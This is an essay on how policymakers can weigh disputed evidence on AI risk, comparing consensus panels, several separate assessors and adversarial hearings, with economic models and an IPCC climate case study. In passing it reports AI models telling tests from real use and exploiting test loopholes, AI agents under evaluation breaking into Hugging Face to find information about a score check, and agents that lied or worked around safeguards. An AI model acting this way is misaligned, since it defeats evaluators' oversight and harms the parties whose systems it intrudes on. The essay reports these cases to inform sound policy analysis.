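# How policymakers can weigh contested evidence on AI risk: agreed assessments, rival assessors and adversarial hearings

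## Why the evidence on AI risk is contested, and three ways to weigh it

General-purpose AI systems are computer models that can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing text, making images and programming. Governments have to decide whether and how to regulate the companies that build them. That decision depends partly on factual questions about what the systems can do, what harm they have done and what harm they may do. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons), malfunctions (systems that are unreliable or slip out of human control) and systemic risks such as disruption to jobs. Some of these harms are already happening and are well documented. Others have not yet been observed, and specialists disagree sharply about how likely they are.

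Legislators who have to act cannot settle that disagreement themselves, but they can choose how to hear the experts. They can ask one panel for a single agreed answer, ask several bodies separately, or have the opposing sides argue in front of someone who decides. Which option makes sense depends on the kind of evidence and why people dispute it.

### What the evidence consists of

Capability tests set a model a task and record whether it succeeds. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A success is good evidence that the model can do that task under those conditions, but weaker evidence that it can do real work, which is usually messier. A failure proves little, since the same model may succeed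 with a better set-up. The task length reported also depends on the success rate required. In August 2025, METR (2025), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, was already describing systems that complete tasks of one to two hours. Most of the gap is probably due to METR's lower threshold, because its best-known figure counts tasks that a model completes only half the time.

Laboratory studies of model behaviour examine what a model tends to do, which can differ from what it is able to do. Researchers construct a situation, such as one where cheating is the easiest way to a good score, and watch what happens. These studies can establish that a behaviour occurs, but not how often it will occur among the 700 million or more people who use the leading systems every week. One result from this work also affects most of the other evidence. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more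 often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release. Once a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour during the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

Incident reports describe failures outside the laboratory. In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) recounts the outside investigation that followed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, with Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, spent six days on OpenAI's premises, unpaid, and analysed roughly 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had done. They concluded that the agents were looking for information about a check on their scores, one that OpenAI never ran. The incident shows that agents can behave this way in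 practice, but not how often they do. Transcripts from one operation cannot reveal how many other runs passed without trouble, or how many similar break-ins nobody noticed.

Forecasts quantify effects of AI that nobody can measure yet. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Cotra discussed a thousandfold disagreement about AI's effect on economic growth. She thinks much of it comes from disagreement over whether advanced AI will speed up science and technology, and then physical infrastructure and manufacturing. Until the forecasts can be checked against what happens, the main lesson of such a wide spread is that a finance ministry should not base a budget on any one of them.

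The remaining kind of evidence is theoretical argument, which can address cases with no data but is only as good as its premises. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Cotra, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the outside world limits how fast AI can progress. A self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to learn from failures in real conditions. Collecting those failures takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues instead that once AI accelerates research, challenges will arrive much faster than human institutions can handle, leaving no time for slow trial and error. Both arguments are coherent, but they imply very different laws, and no experiment available today can decide between them.

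### Where the disputes come from

Part of the trouble is that a careful study takes months to design, run and write up, and by then the systems in it are out of date. A synthesis of such studies is even more dated. Bengio and his colleagues' report came out in February 2026, and by April US government agencies were reportedly using Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model that could find severe vulnerabilities in all major web browsers and operating systems.

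The companies that build the models also decide who may examine them, and on what terms. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, lists voluntary agreements between the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, and xAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. The executive order of June 2026 on testing such models also set up a voluntary framework. Access can differ even between agencies of the same government. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos Preview in April, while CISA, the agency responsible for defending civilian networks, reportedly had no access to it.

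The companies also produce a good deal of the evidence. Security analyses by AI developers are a main source for the claim that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. Kapoor (2026), in *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, argues for independent evaluation because readers can easily dismiss a company's own demonstration as puffery, even when it is sound.

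Tobacco companies served their commercial interests by playing down the danger and calling for more research. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, contends that AI companies instead serve theirs by flooding public debate with potential future risks. On that view, a developer's warning deserves as much suspicion as its reassurance. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complains in *The Adolescence of Technology* that in 2023 and 2024 some of the loudest voices on AI risk demanded extreme action without evidence to justify it. Neither accusation establishes whether a particular warning is true. A motive gives policymakers reason to check a claim, but they need access to do so.

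Experts also disagree about which kinds of argument should count. Health officials are used to randomised trials, while other fields of policy accept much weaker evidence. In 2025, METR's capability tests showed rapid improvement in AI, but its randomised trial found that experienced programmers took longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools. METR worried publicly that people would overgeneralise from the trial and conclude that the tools were not capable or useful. The two results are compatible, since a model can finish self-contained tasks and still slow down an expert who knows the code well. But someone who trusted only field trials and someone who trusted only capability tests would have reached opposite conclusions about AI that year. There is a separate disagreement about the evidentiary standard, which is how strong evidence must be to justify a given policy.

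Finally, people often present a dispute about values as one about facts. Morris (2026), in *VET*, proposes sorting claims about AI along three dimensions: valence (roughly, whether AI is good or bad), effectiveness (how well it works) and trajectory (where it is heading). She uses them to compare four common narratives, which she labels hype, doom, denial and normalcy. The sorting helps because scientists can answer only some of these questions. Suppose two officials both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%. One wants strict licensing and the other wants none, because they differ over how much present benefit to give up for protection against an unlikely disaster. More research on the probability will not resolve their disagreement, though each may find it easier to dispute the estimate than to defend a view about acceptable risk.

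### The evidence dilemma and three ways to respond

Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting early risks needless or ineffective rules, which can become entrenched, while waiting for strong evidence may leave it too late to prevent the harm. Better studies ease the dilemma but do not remove it, because AI systems keep changing while the studies run. The two mistakes are also not always equally serious. A legislature can repeal a bad reporting rule with some effort, but it cannot undo a release of dangerous information.

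One response is a consensus assessment, in which one expert body reviews the evidence and issues a single report that its members broadly accept. The main attempts are the *International AI Safety Report* and the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. This approach could give all parties a common set of facts that is hard to dismiss. But members may describe a real disagreement so vaguely that everyone can accept the wording, or they may all be wrong because they share the same data and assumptions.

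In a plural assessment, two or more bodies assess the same question separately, and the policymaker sees all their answers. If they agree, that is stronger evidence than if they had reached agreement by working together. If they differ, the policymaker learns that the question is unsettled. But a politician can pick whichever answer suits them. The assessors may also be less independent than they seem, for example if they all rely on the same test results from one company.

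In an adversarial hearing, opposing sides present evidence and question each other before someone who judges or decides. Each side has a strong motive to find weak points in the other's case, including ones that a polite committee might leave alone. But hearings reward skilful advocacy and the money to pay for it, and they can make a question look evenly balanced when the evidence strongly favours one side.

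### Science as a court

In a 2026 essay subtitled "Will we agree about AI risks in time?", Ajeya Cotra considers how much unsettled evidence these bodies should admit. The essay appeared on Planned Obsolescence, the blog she founded with Kelsey Piper. Cotra worries more than most people about catastrophe from AI, but she starts by defending the conservatism of science against people who share her worry.

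Cotra compares science to a criminal trial. A court excludes some information that would help a perfectly rational observer, such as a rumour about where the defendant was or the fact that he seems shifty. Science has similar rules about what evidence it admits, so it reaches the truth later than it could and later than some farsighted individuals do. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of human carbon dioxide emissions in 1896. Scientific consensus took about another eighty years by her rough count, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report in 1990.

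What the delay buys is agreement among people who started far apart. Cotra puts this in terms of Bayes' rule, on which a person's odds on a claim after seeing some evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, that is, how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a sceptic starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 that some AI danger is real, and a worrier starts at even odds. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 moves the sceptic to 1 to 100, or about 1%, and the worrier to 10 to 1, or about 91%, so they still cannot agree on a policy. Evidence with a ratio of 100,000 moves the sceptic to 100 to 1, and now both are at least 99% sure. Scientific norms call for evidence strong enough to convince both. Rumours and clever speculation may have a ratio above 1, but nobody agrees by how much,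 and people with an interest in the answer can manufacture them. Preregistration (publishing the plan of a study before running it), reproducibility and peer review are meant to address these problems, since an outsider can check whether a researcher followed a rule much more easily than whether the researcher is honest.

The rules also keep cranks out. In 2024 the newsletter *AI Snake Oil* argued that probabilities of existential catastrophe from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Cotra disagrees with it about the danger but has sympathy for the rule it proposes. She expects that if governments loosened the link between policy and established science, the result would more likely be vaccine bans and other "destructive crackpottery" than well-made AI law. She offers this as a guess, supported only by a parallel with courts, where she thinks looser rules would mostly help the state punish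 people it finds inconvenient. The guess is reasonable, because whoever drafts an exception for good speculation can't control who uses it next.

Yet Cotra also thinks that with AI, these norms have a serious chance of getting people killed, because the field moves faster than science can describe it. Her example is METR's trial of programmers. She works at METR, as Rob Wiblin notes when introducing their interview, so she is describing her own colleagues' difficulties.

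METR (2026) reports two trials in which a random draw decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. In the original study, with data from February to June 2025, tasks with AI took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The second trial began that August with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. By then many programmers did not want to work without AI, and some refused to join. Of those who did join, between 30% and 50% said they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. The trial was therefore losing the people and tasks for which AI probably saved the most time. In the raw results, AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning programmers (from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more), and both intervals include no effect. METR believes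 the true speed-up was probably larger, but calls its data "very weak evidence" of how much.

The example is good, though a bit less tidy than the essay suggests. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which Cotra does not mention. METR thinks the cut probably drove some people away, even if enthusiasm for the tools was the main cause. The failure was also specific to one design, in which programmers choose their own tasks before the draw. METR's list of alternatives includes fixed tasks, shorter and more intensive experiments with better pay, and records of how programmers work in practice. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside re-analysis, still got estimates from the damaged data. It found speed-ups of between 5% and 25% depending on the context, although some of its values were deliberately chosen on the high side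 to test how much the missing tasks might matter. The episode shows that a respected method took half a year to produce an answer too imprecise to use, on a question much easier than whether AI could cause a catastrophe, but it does not show that science cannot keep up with AI.

Cotra is fairly hopeful. She does not expect evidence as solid as that linking tobacco to lung cancer, but she thinks a consensus strong enough to support serious technical standards could still come in time. Some questions that were speculative ten or fifteen years ago, such as whether anyone would let AI agents run on the internet without a human in the loop, now have answers, and there are thousands of public examples of agents that lied, cheated or worked around safeguards. She thinks fast progress could also speed up consensus, because it gives researchers new things to test. That seems right for behaviour that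 first appears in small, survivable forms. It is much less reassuring about any danger whose first clear instance is also the disaster, because a government would then have to decide using forecasts and theoretical arguments, which the conservative rules exclude.

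## When several assessors or opposing advocates should do better than one panel

Asking four bodies about an AI risk costs much more than asking one, and a hearing takes months that a regulator may not have. Statisticians and economists have worked out when the extra money and time should produce a better answer. Their results are theorems, so they are useful only to the extent that their assumptions are realistic.

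### Assessors who make the same mistakes

Imagine that n assessors estimate the same quantity, say the number of serious cyberattacks that AI will make possible next year. Each is wrong by some amount. Their errors average out to zero in the long run and have the same variance s² (the average squared error). The correlation r describes how far any two assessors err together. It is 0 if one assessor's mistake gives no clue to another's, and 1 if they always make the same mistake. The policymaker takes the plain average of the estimates. To get its variance, add up n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of rs², then divide by n². This simplifies to:

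variance of the average = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

With four assessors and r = 0, the variance is 0.25s², so the typical error, which is the square root of the variance, halves. With r = 0.6, the variance is (0.6 + 0.4/4)s² = 0.70s², and the typical error falls by only 16%. A hundred such assessors would reduce the variance to 0.604s², and no number of them could reduce it below 0.6s². Two assessors with unrelated errors would do better, with a variance of 0.5s².

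*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that dependent sources provide as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. The four assessors in the example provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

A correlation of 0.6 is easy to reach. If part of each assessor's error comes from material they all use and the rest is independent, r is the shared part's fraction of the error variance. Four national agencies might have separate staff, budgets and ministers but all rely on one developer's test results. If the model behaved better under test than it does in use, all four will be too optimistic, and their agreement will look like confirmation. A minister who took the four for independent would believe the typical error had halved, when it was still 84% of a single agency's.

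The formula does not show that four bodies are more accurate than one panel. A panel also pools many people's judgements, and if its members get better data than separate bodies would, its error variance may well be under 0.70s². Separate work can keep r down, because people who work apart have less chance to persuade each other of a mistake. But this only helps with mistakes that come from discussion, so where mistakes come from the data, a government would do better to pay for a new kind of evidence than for another assessment of the existing evidence.

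Nobody knows r in practice. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared ways of getting people to judge correlations. Asking for the correlation directly gave less variable answers than deriving it from other judgements, and training helped somewhat. It is probably easier to ask each assessor which data it used, which at least lets the policymaker avoid counting the same test twice. *Combining Overlapping Information* covers the case where experts' opinions depend on each other because they share information. The formula also assumes that the assessors are equally good and that their errors have no consistent direction. If one body is much better than the others, a plain average gives its judgement too little weight, and if all the assessors err in the same direction, averaging doesn't correct the shared error.

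### What rivals reveal

The assessors discussed so far were honest. But much of the evidence on AI comes from companies with a stake in the answer. Can a policymaker learn the truth from people who care more about winning the argument than about being accurate?

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) analyses parties who already know the relevant facts and can prove them, and who can withhold facts but not forge them. Whether the decision-maker needs rival parties then depends on how shrewdly she interprets a party's failure to disclose something.

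Suppose a developer has scored its model on a safety test from 1 to 10 and can publish the score or keep quiet. A shrewd regulator reasons that a developer with a 10 would publish it, so a silent developer must have a 9 or less. But then a developer with a 9 would also publish, to avoid being taken for something worse. The same reasoning applies to an 8, and so on down, until only a developer with a 1 would keep quiet. Economists call this unravelling. It doesn't require an opposing advocate, provided the regulator knows what the developer could have shown and what it wants her to believe.

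A less shrewd regulator infers nothing from a developer's silence and learns only what someone tells her. A rival helps her because the developer's critic will benefit from disclosing facts that embarrass the developer, and so will disclose them. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition is that, whatever the truth is, at least one party must want it known. Two AI companies that compete fiercely for customers may not meet this condition, because if both want light regulation and their models share a flaw, neither has a reason to mention it.

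Unravelling also works less well outside theory. Most restaurants do not post their hygiene grades unless the law requires it, and universities tend to publicise the rankings in which they do well. One reason is that outsiders often cannot tell what a silent party knows. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, showed that the unravelling argument loses its force in that case. If the regulator is unsure whether the developer ran the test, the developer's silence may just mean that it didn't. Requiring developers to list the tests they had run, even without the scores, would therefore make their silence easier to interpret.

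### Why an advocate may look harder than an investigator

Milgrom and Roberts assumed the facts had already been found, whereas Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked who would make the effort to find them. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, restate Dewatripont and Tirole's model, which is easy to apply to AI policy.

A government can tighten its rules on AI, loosen them or leave them alone. There may be a strong case for tightening and, independently, a strong case for loosening. Investigating either takes effort that only the investigator can observe. The government can see the evidence it receives but cannot prove to a third party what that evidence is worth, so it can reward investigators only according to the decision it makes. If it receives evidence for only one change, it makes that change. If it receives evidence for both or neither, it leaves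 the rules as they are.

This is awkward for a single investigator who has to look at both sides. If she found a good case for tightening and then a good case for loosening, the two would cancel out, and she would earn the same as if she had found nothing.

In an invented example, each search costs $100,000 in effort and succeeds 30% of the time. An investigator who searches only one side has a 30% chance of changing policy. If she searches both, policy changes only when exactly one search succeeds, which has probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%. The second search therefore adds only 12 percentage points. To make that search worthwhile for her, the government has to offer about $833,000 for a policy change, and on average she collects $350,000 for $200,000 of work. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no reward for a policy change would get her to do both.

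With two advocates, each advocate gets a reward only if the government adopts the change they argue for. An advocate who searches wins with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%, and one who doesn't search never wins. A reward of about $476,000 is therefore enough to make searching worthwhile. Each advocate collects $100,000 on average, so the government pays exactly what the two searches cost.

This argument may not apply well to a scientific panel, whose members usually have other jobs and no bonus that depends on the decision, and many of whom want to get the answer right. It applies better to the head of a commissioned inquiry, whose career may benefit from a report that changes something. The argument also assumes that nobody can pay for evidence directly. That may matter less than it seems, because *Partisan Advocates* extends the analysis to contracts that reward information itself and still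 finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents.

Timing causes a further problem, which is the subject of Beniers and colleagues' own paper. If both sides search at once and one finds something early, the other can no longer win outright and may give up. The government can keep that side working by also paying when the rules stay the same, but then it sometimes pays advocates who did nothing. Letting one side finish before the other starts avoids this, because the government can set the second advocate's reward after seeing what the first one found. But this makes the decision slower, or the search less thorough if the deadline is fixed, and either could be a serious drawback when AI systems are changing so fast.

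### Who has to prove it

Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998) compares an arbitrator who hears two opposed parties with one who investigates the matter himself (the inquisitorial procedure). In Shin's model, the adversarial procedure is strictly better, even though he assumes that the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from cases where nobody proves anything, because the arbitrator can still choose which side loses by default.

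In a simplified version, a model is initially as likely to be dangerous as safe. The developer has an 80% chance of having proof of which it is, and a critic has a 30% chance. Neither can forge proof, and each shows it only if it helps their case. Suppose both stay silent. If the model is dangerous, the developer would withhold any proof, so both are silent whenever the critic has none, which has a probability of 70%. If the model is safe, the critic would withhold any proof, so both are silent whenever the developer has none, which has a probability of 20%. The odds of danger are therefore 70 to 20, a probability of about 78%, and the arbitrator should rule against the developer.

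An arbitrator who follows this rule is right about every dangerous model and 80% of safe ones, so 90% overall. An impartial investigator who has proof 55% of the time (the average of the two parties) and guesses otherwise is right 77.5% of the time. The arbitrator does better because silence from a party who probably knows the answer is evidence, while an investigator who finds no proof learns nothing from that.

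In the same example, the hearing's advantage can disappear. If both parties had proof 55% of the time, the arbitrator and the investigator would each be right 77.5% of the time. If the arbitrator ruled for the developer unless the critic proved danger, he would be right only 65% of the time, less often than the investigator. So a legislature that chooses hearings still has to decide who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. It should usually be the party best placed to know, which is nearly always the developer when the question is what a model can do.

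Not all economic theory favours opposing sides. Kim (2015), in *Centralized vs. Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony*, compared experts hired by the parties with experts appointed by the judge. In his model all experts are equally good, and each may find a clue that is right more often than not. Parties suppress clues that hurt them, so for the same number of experts the judge decides more accurately with those she appoints. But at some fees a party would hire an expert and the court would not, so the choice is between biased advice and none. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weighed the parties' better information against the neutrality of an idealised investigator. Each party presents its most favourable evidence, while the investigator averages a sample. Neither procedure was better in every case.

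The disagreement with Shin is smaller than it looks. Opposing parties are useful when they know things a neutral expert would not, or will search for evidence in places a neutral expert would not. When a neutral expert could find out just as much, the parties mainly make the evidence more selective. Safety tests on an unreleased model are an example of the first case, and published studies of AI and jobs are closer to the second.

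There is little laboratory evidence on any of this. Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) knew of four experimental works, from 1972 to 2014, that compared adversarial and inquisitorial procedures, including one by Block and co-authors in 2000. These focused on whether relevant information came out and whether the decisions were accurate. *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding* (Block and Parker, 2000) used experimental data to directly test Shin's idea that adversarial and inquisitorial deciders react differently when the decisive facts never come out.

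The experimental designs are better suited to a theory of trials than to choosing between institutions. As Guerra and colleagues point out, the experimenters took the disputes as given and left out what the proceedings cost, whether the parties would settle and whether the prospect of a trial deterred bad behaviour, all of which matter to a regulator. A regulator might reject a procedure that finds more facts per case if it costs several times as much, or choose one that finds fewer if developers test more carefully because they expect it.

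### Money, secrets and judges who cannot follow

In the models, each side has the means to make its case. In *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, Demougin and Deffains (2008) found that a given level of justice costs society less under the adversarial rule. But they also found that the inquisitorial rule may still be better, because the state controls all the spending on investigation, whereas opposing parties can investigate only as far as their wealth allows. A university group facing a company with a large legal budget would be similarly limited. If the group can't afford to investigate, the decision-maker hears only the company's side, and a trusting decision-maker will believe it.

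Inviting more critics may not fix this. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing a verifiable fact is costly, a decision-maker can be worse off with more informants, because the more one informant reveals, the less reason another has to reveal anything. Paying one critic properly is probably a better use of public money than inviting ten to appear at their own expense.

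Funding a critic does not help if the evidence is on a company's servers and the critic cannot see it. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the critic produces the damaging fact because he already has it. Without the access that OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators, a critic would have had little to contradict the company with. A regulator can still count a company's silence against it, but Shin (1994) showed that she can do so only to the extent that she can tell what the company knows. For this kind of evidence, a power to demand documents matters more than a right to cross-examine.

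When nobody can verify a claim, a forecaster who has no wish to persuade anyone and whose record others can check seems a better source than two advocates with opposing aims. Vaccari (2023) notes that a decision-maker can rely on well-informed interested parties when the drawbacks of misreporting are large enough to deter it, and that in many situations they are not. For example, someone can exaggerate a forecast that AI will transform the economy by 2030 without consequence, and no document available today would expose the exaggeration. A second opinion may still be worth having, since Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari cite theoretical work in which consulting several parties helps even when their information cannot be verified.

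Even when all the evidence is available, someone has to interpret it. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision-Making*, modelled a court where both sides know all the facts and compete only over how to interpret them. If the judge can always tell which interpretation fits the evidence better, a side that exaggerates can lose to a slightly more accurate account, so both sides end up proposing the best interpretation.

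A judge who makes mistakes changes this. In the model, if one account fits the evidence k times as well as its rival, it wins with probability

k^λ / (k^λ + 1)

where λ measures how well the judge can tell them apart. Say that one side puts a risk at 2%, the other at 20%, and the evidence fits the lower figure four times as well. With λ = 1 the judge picks the lower figure 80% of the time, and her verdict averages 5.6%. With λ = 0.5 she picks it 67% of the time and the average rises to 8%. When λ is zero she is tossing a coin, and the average is 11%.

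Each side therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and Froeb and colleagues found that the resulting bias favours whichever side offers the more extreme and less likely account. The bias shrinks as the judge improves or as evidence accumulates. This is a problem for hearings on the most speculative AI risks, where evidence is scarce and even specialists struggle to judge it. The extreme account could equally be that there is no risk.

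Cross-examination is the traditional remedy for one-sided testimony. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, started from a set-up close to Shin's and added an examiner who tries to show that the other side has withheld something. Skilful questioning sometimes catches a witness who has done so, but it also makes some honest witnesses look dishonest. With the evidence held fixed, cross-examination does not change the total rate of error, but it turns some wrong rulings in favour of the person under examination into wrong rulings in favour of the examiner. Both sides also have less reason to gather evidence, so decisions get worse overall.

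Letting the witness's own side ask further questions afterwards undoes much of the harm. For the same evidence, errors are then lower than with no cross-examination, although the witness's side still has less incentive to gather evidence. Fluet and Lanzi note that questioning by the court can have the same effect. A legislative committee that allows each expert a few minutes of hostile questions and no time to answer properly has probably chosen the worst of these arrangements.

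### When the disagreement changes the decision

Sometimes a policymaker can skip all this, because the assessors disagree about the risk and agree, without realising it, about what to do.

Suppose a measure costs C and would prevent a fraction e of a loss L, and the loss has probability p. Without the measure, the expected loss is pL. With it, the government pays C for certain and still expects to lose p(1 − e)L. The measure is cheaper on average if peL is greater than C, which is to say if

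p > C/(eL)

Suppose a security rule would cost $250 million and prevent half of a possible $100 billion loss. Its expected savings exceed its cost if the probability of the loss is above 0.5% ($250 million divided by $50 billion). One assessor puts that probability at 1% and another at 20%. The first expects the rule to save $500 million and the second $10 billion. Both figures exceed the cost, so the government can adopt the rule without finding out which assessor is right.

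If the rule costs $2.5 billion instead, the threshold is 5% and the two assessors' estimates lead to different decisions, so it is worth paying to find out more. If the 1% estimate is right, the rule would spend $2.5 billion to prevent $500 million in expected losses, wasting $2 billion. A minister who thinks the two assessors equally likely to be right should use their average, 10.5%, and adopt the rule. She would then have an even chance of wasting that $2 billion, so an inquiry that settled the matter at once would be worth up to $1 billion. A real inquiry would be worth less because it takes time and settles less.

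Probability may also be the wrong thing to argue about. If a sceptic thinks the $2.5 billion rule would prevent only 5% of the loss, his threshold is 50%, so he could accept the 20% estimate and still oppose the rule. A hearing on how likely the danger is would not change his position, but one on whether the rule works might.

The comparison is crude. It treats losing $100 billion once as no worse than losing $1 billion a hundred times, though a country might never recover from the single loss. For a catastrophe that kills a large share of humanity, any value of L is disputable and so large that the threshold falls close to zero, and the rule would approve almost any measure that might help. The comparison also leaves out who pays, who benefits and whether the measure infringes anyone's rights. A measure can also create new dangers, for example by pushing development towards less careful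 companies, and these should be counted too.

It also treats the choice as now or never, when a government can often start with a cheap measure and tighten it later, or accept the risk of waiting for better evidence. And the rule needs a single probability. If estimates of 1% and 20% come from people who read the same test results, or from advocates paid to disagree, averaging them doesn't remove whatever was wrong with them.

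## Climate science: one intergovernmental assessment and a government-commissioned challenge

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) probably produces the world's best-known consensus assessments, and people who want a scientific panel on AI often have it in mind. It belongs to its 195 member governments and does no research of its own. Every five to seven years, its authors review published work on how the climate is changing, how the changes affect people and ecosystems, and how to limit them.

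In 2025 the US Department of Energy asked five researchers who thought the mainstream view exaggerated the danger of climate change to write their own review, which took them about two months. The department wanted to provide the organised challenge that critics had long argued the IPCC needed.

### How the IPCC makes a report

An IPCC report starts with a scoping meeting, where invited experts draft an outline. The member governments then approve the outline, so they have a say in which questions the scientists will answer before anyone writes a chapter. Governments and observer organisations nominate volunteer authors, and the IPCC's bureau, a group of scientists whom the governments elect, chooses among them. The bureau looks for expertise and for a mix of countries, sexes and levels of experience.

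Experts comment on a first draft, and almost anyone who declares relevant expertise can take part. Experts and governments then comment on a second draft. The authors have to answer each comment in writing, and review editors, who did not write the chapter, check that the authors have taken the comments seriously. For the physical-science volume of the sixth assessment, published in 2021, 234 authors dealt with more than 78,000 comments. The IPCC publishes the comments and replies afterwards, so anyone can look up who objected to a passage and how the authors replied.

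Finally, government delegates meet the authors to approve the Summary for Policymakers, the only part most officials will read. They go through it line by line until no government objects to the wording. The delegates cannot add claims that the chapters do not support, and the authors are there to stop them. The governments accept the full chapters as a whole, without editing them line by line.

A government that has agreed to every sentence of the summary will find it hard to dismiss it later as the opinion of foreign academics. But delegations can also remove accurate statements that they find awkward. The full report on limiting emissions included figures that grouped countries by income, but delegations cut them from the summary in Berlin in 2014. Someone who reads only the summary will not know that anything is missing. In *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, Hulme suggests that governments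 in such disputes may simply be defending their interests, or may sincerely disagree with the authors about where science ends and politics begins.

The IPCC has always had some dissenters but has never done much to report their views. In the foreword to the first physical-science report in 1990, co-chair John Houghton acknowledged a minority of opinions that the authors had been unable to accommodate. The rules now allow formal minority reports on the summaries, but Hulme notes that hardly anyone files one. Before the sixth assessment, the IPCC told its chapter teams to seek the "full range of views" but didn't explain what that meant or how to do it.

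The IPCC has been keen to show how many people took part in its assessments. In 2007 it advertised the fourth assessment as the work of more than 2,500 expert reviewers and 450 lead authors from over 130 countries. Two years later Kevin Rudd, then Australia's prime minister, told his opponents that 4,000 government-appointed scientists had reached the same conclusion. These totals overstate how many people checked any one claim. Reviewers need not agree with the final text, and a sentence about ice sheets may rest on the judgement of a chapter team of about fifteen people. Because the team members have read the same papers, their errors are likely to be correlated.

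### Words with fixed meanings

IPCC authors use calibrated language, in which certain words stand for stated levels of probability or confidence. "Virtually certain" means a probability of at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90% and "likely" at least 66%. "About as likely as not" covers 33% to 66%, and the scale continues down to "exceptionally unlikely", at 1% or less. On a separate scale, authors rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how far the studies agree. They are supposed to give a probability only when the evidence is good enough to support one.

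Because the IPCC's likelihood terms have fixed meanings, readers can follow a judgement from one report to the next. In 2001 the IPCC called it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. In 2007 it said "very likely", and in 2013, for a slightly reworded claim, "extremely likely", which means at least 95%. In 2021 it dropped the probability and called human influence on warming unequivocal. In the same report it also identified what it knew less well, expressing low confidence in estimates of how much thawing permafrost will add to warming.

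The language works less well for readers who don't know the scale. In 2009 David Budescu and his co-authors found that people took the IPCC's phrases to mean something closer to even odds than the IPCC intended, though printing the numbers beside the words helped. Even readers who know the scale can overlook that up to a third of the probability may lie outside a "likely" range, and many decisions about safety depend mainly on the outcomes outside that range.

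### The 2007 sea-level estimate

In its fourth assessment, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s. The range excluded any future rapid changes in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, an omission the IPCC noted beside it. Satellites had recently shown some glaciers speeding up, but the models of the time could not reproduce this, and the IPCC thought the published research was too limited to support a number. It also estimated that faster ice flow might add another 0.1 to 0.2 metres if it grew in step with temperature, and did not rule out a larger contribution.

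Most people remembered 0.59 metres. The equivalent figure in the 2001 report was 0.88 metres. Much of the difference came from a different way of calculating the range, but it made the danger seem to have shrunk.

James Hansen, then a NASA climate scientist, blamed what he called scientific reticence. He thought the need to agree had led the authors to discount new and uncertain work on ice sheets. Michael Oppenheimer and three co-authors made a broader case the same year in "The Limits of Consensus", a short article in *Science*. They argued that governments now needed "a full exploration of uncertainty", especially of improbable but very damaging outcomes, more than they needed the IPCC to establish that there was a consensus.

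Suppose a flood barrier costs $1 billion and would prevent a $20 billion loss if the sea rose by more than a metre. It is worth building if the chance of that rise is above 5%. The experts could agree on the 2007 range, but a rise of more than a metre lay beyond it, and most of the chance of such a rise depended on the process that the range left out. A city therefore could not use the range to judge whether the chance was 1% or 10%.

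It is less clear that the need for consensus caused the gap. The authors were open about it, and Hulme traces the controversy to uncertainty about how to model ice. A single author in 2007 might also have refused to give a number. But a panel whose members must agree on one range has a reason to leave out anything they cannot agree on. Hulme suggests that the IPCC could have asked experts for their individual estimates and published the spread, a method called expert elicitation.

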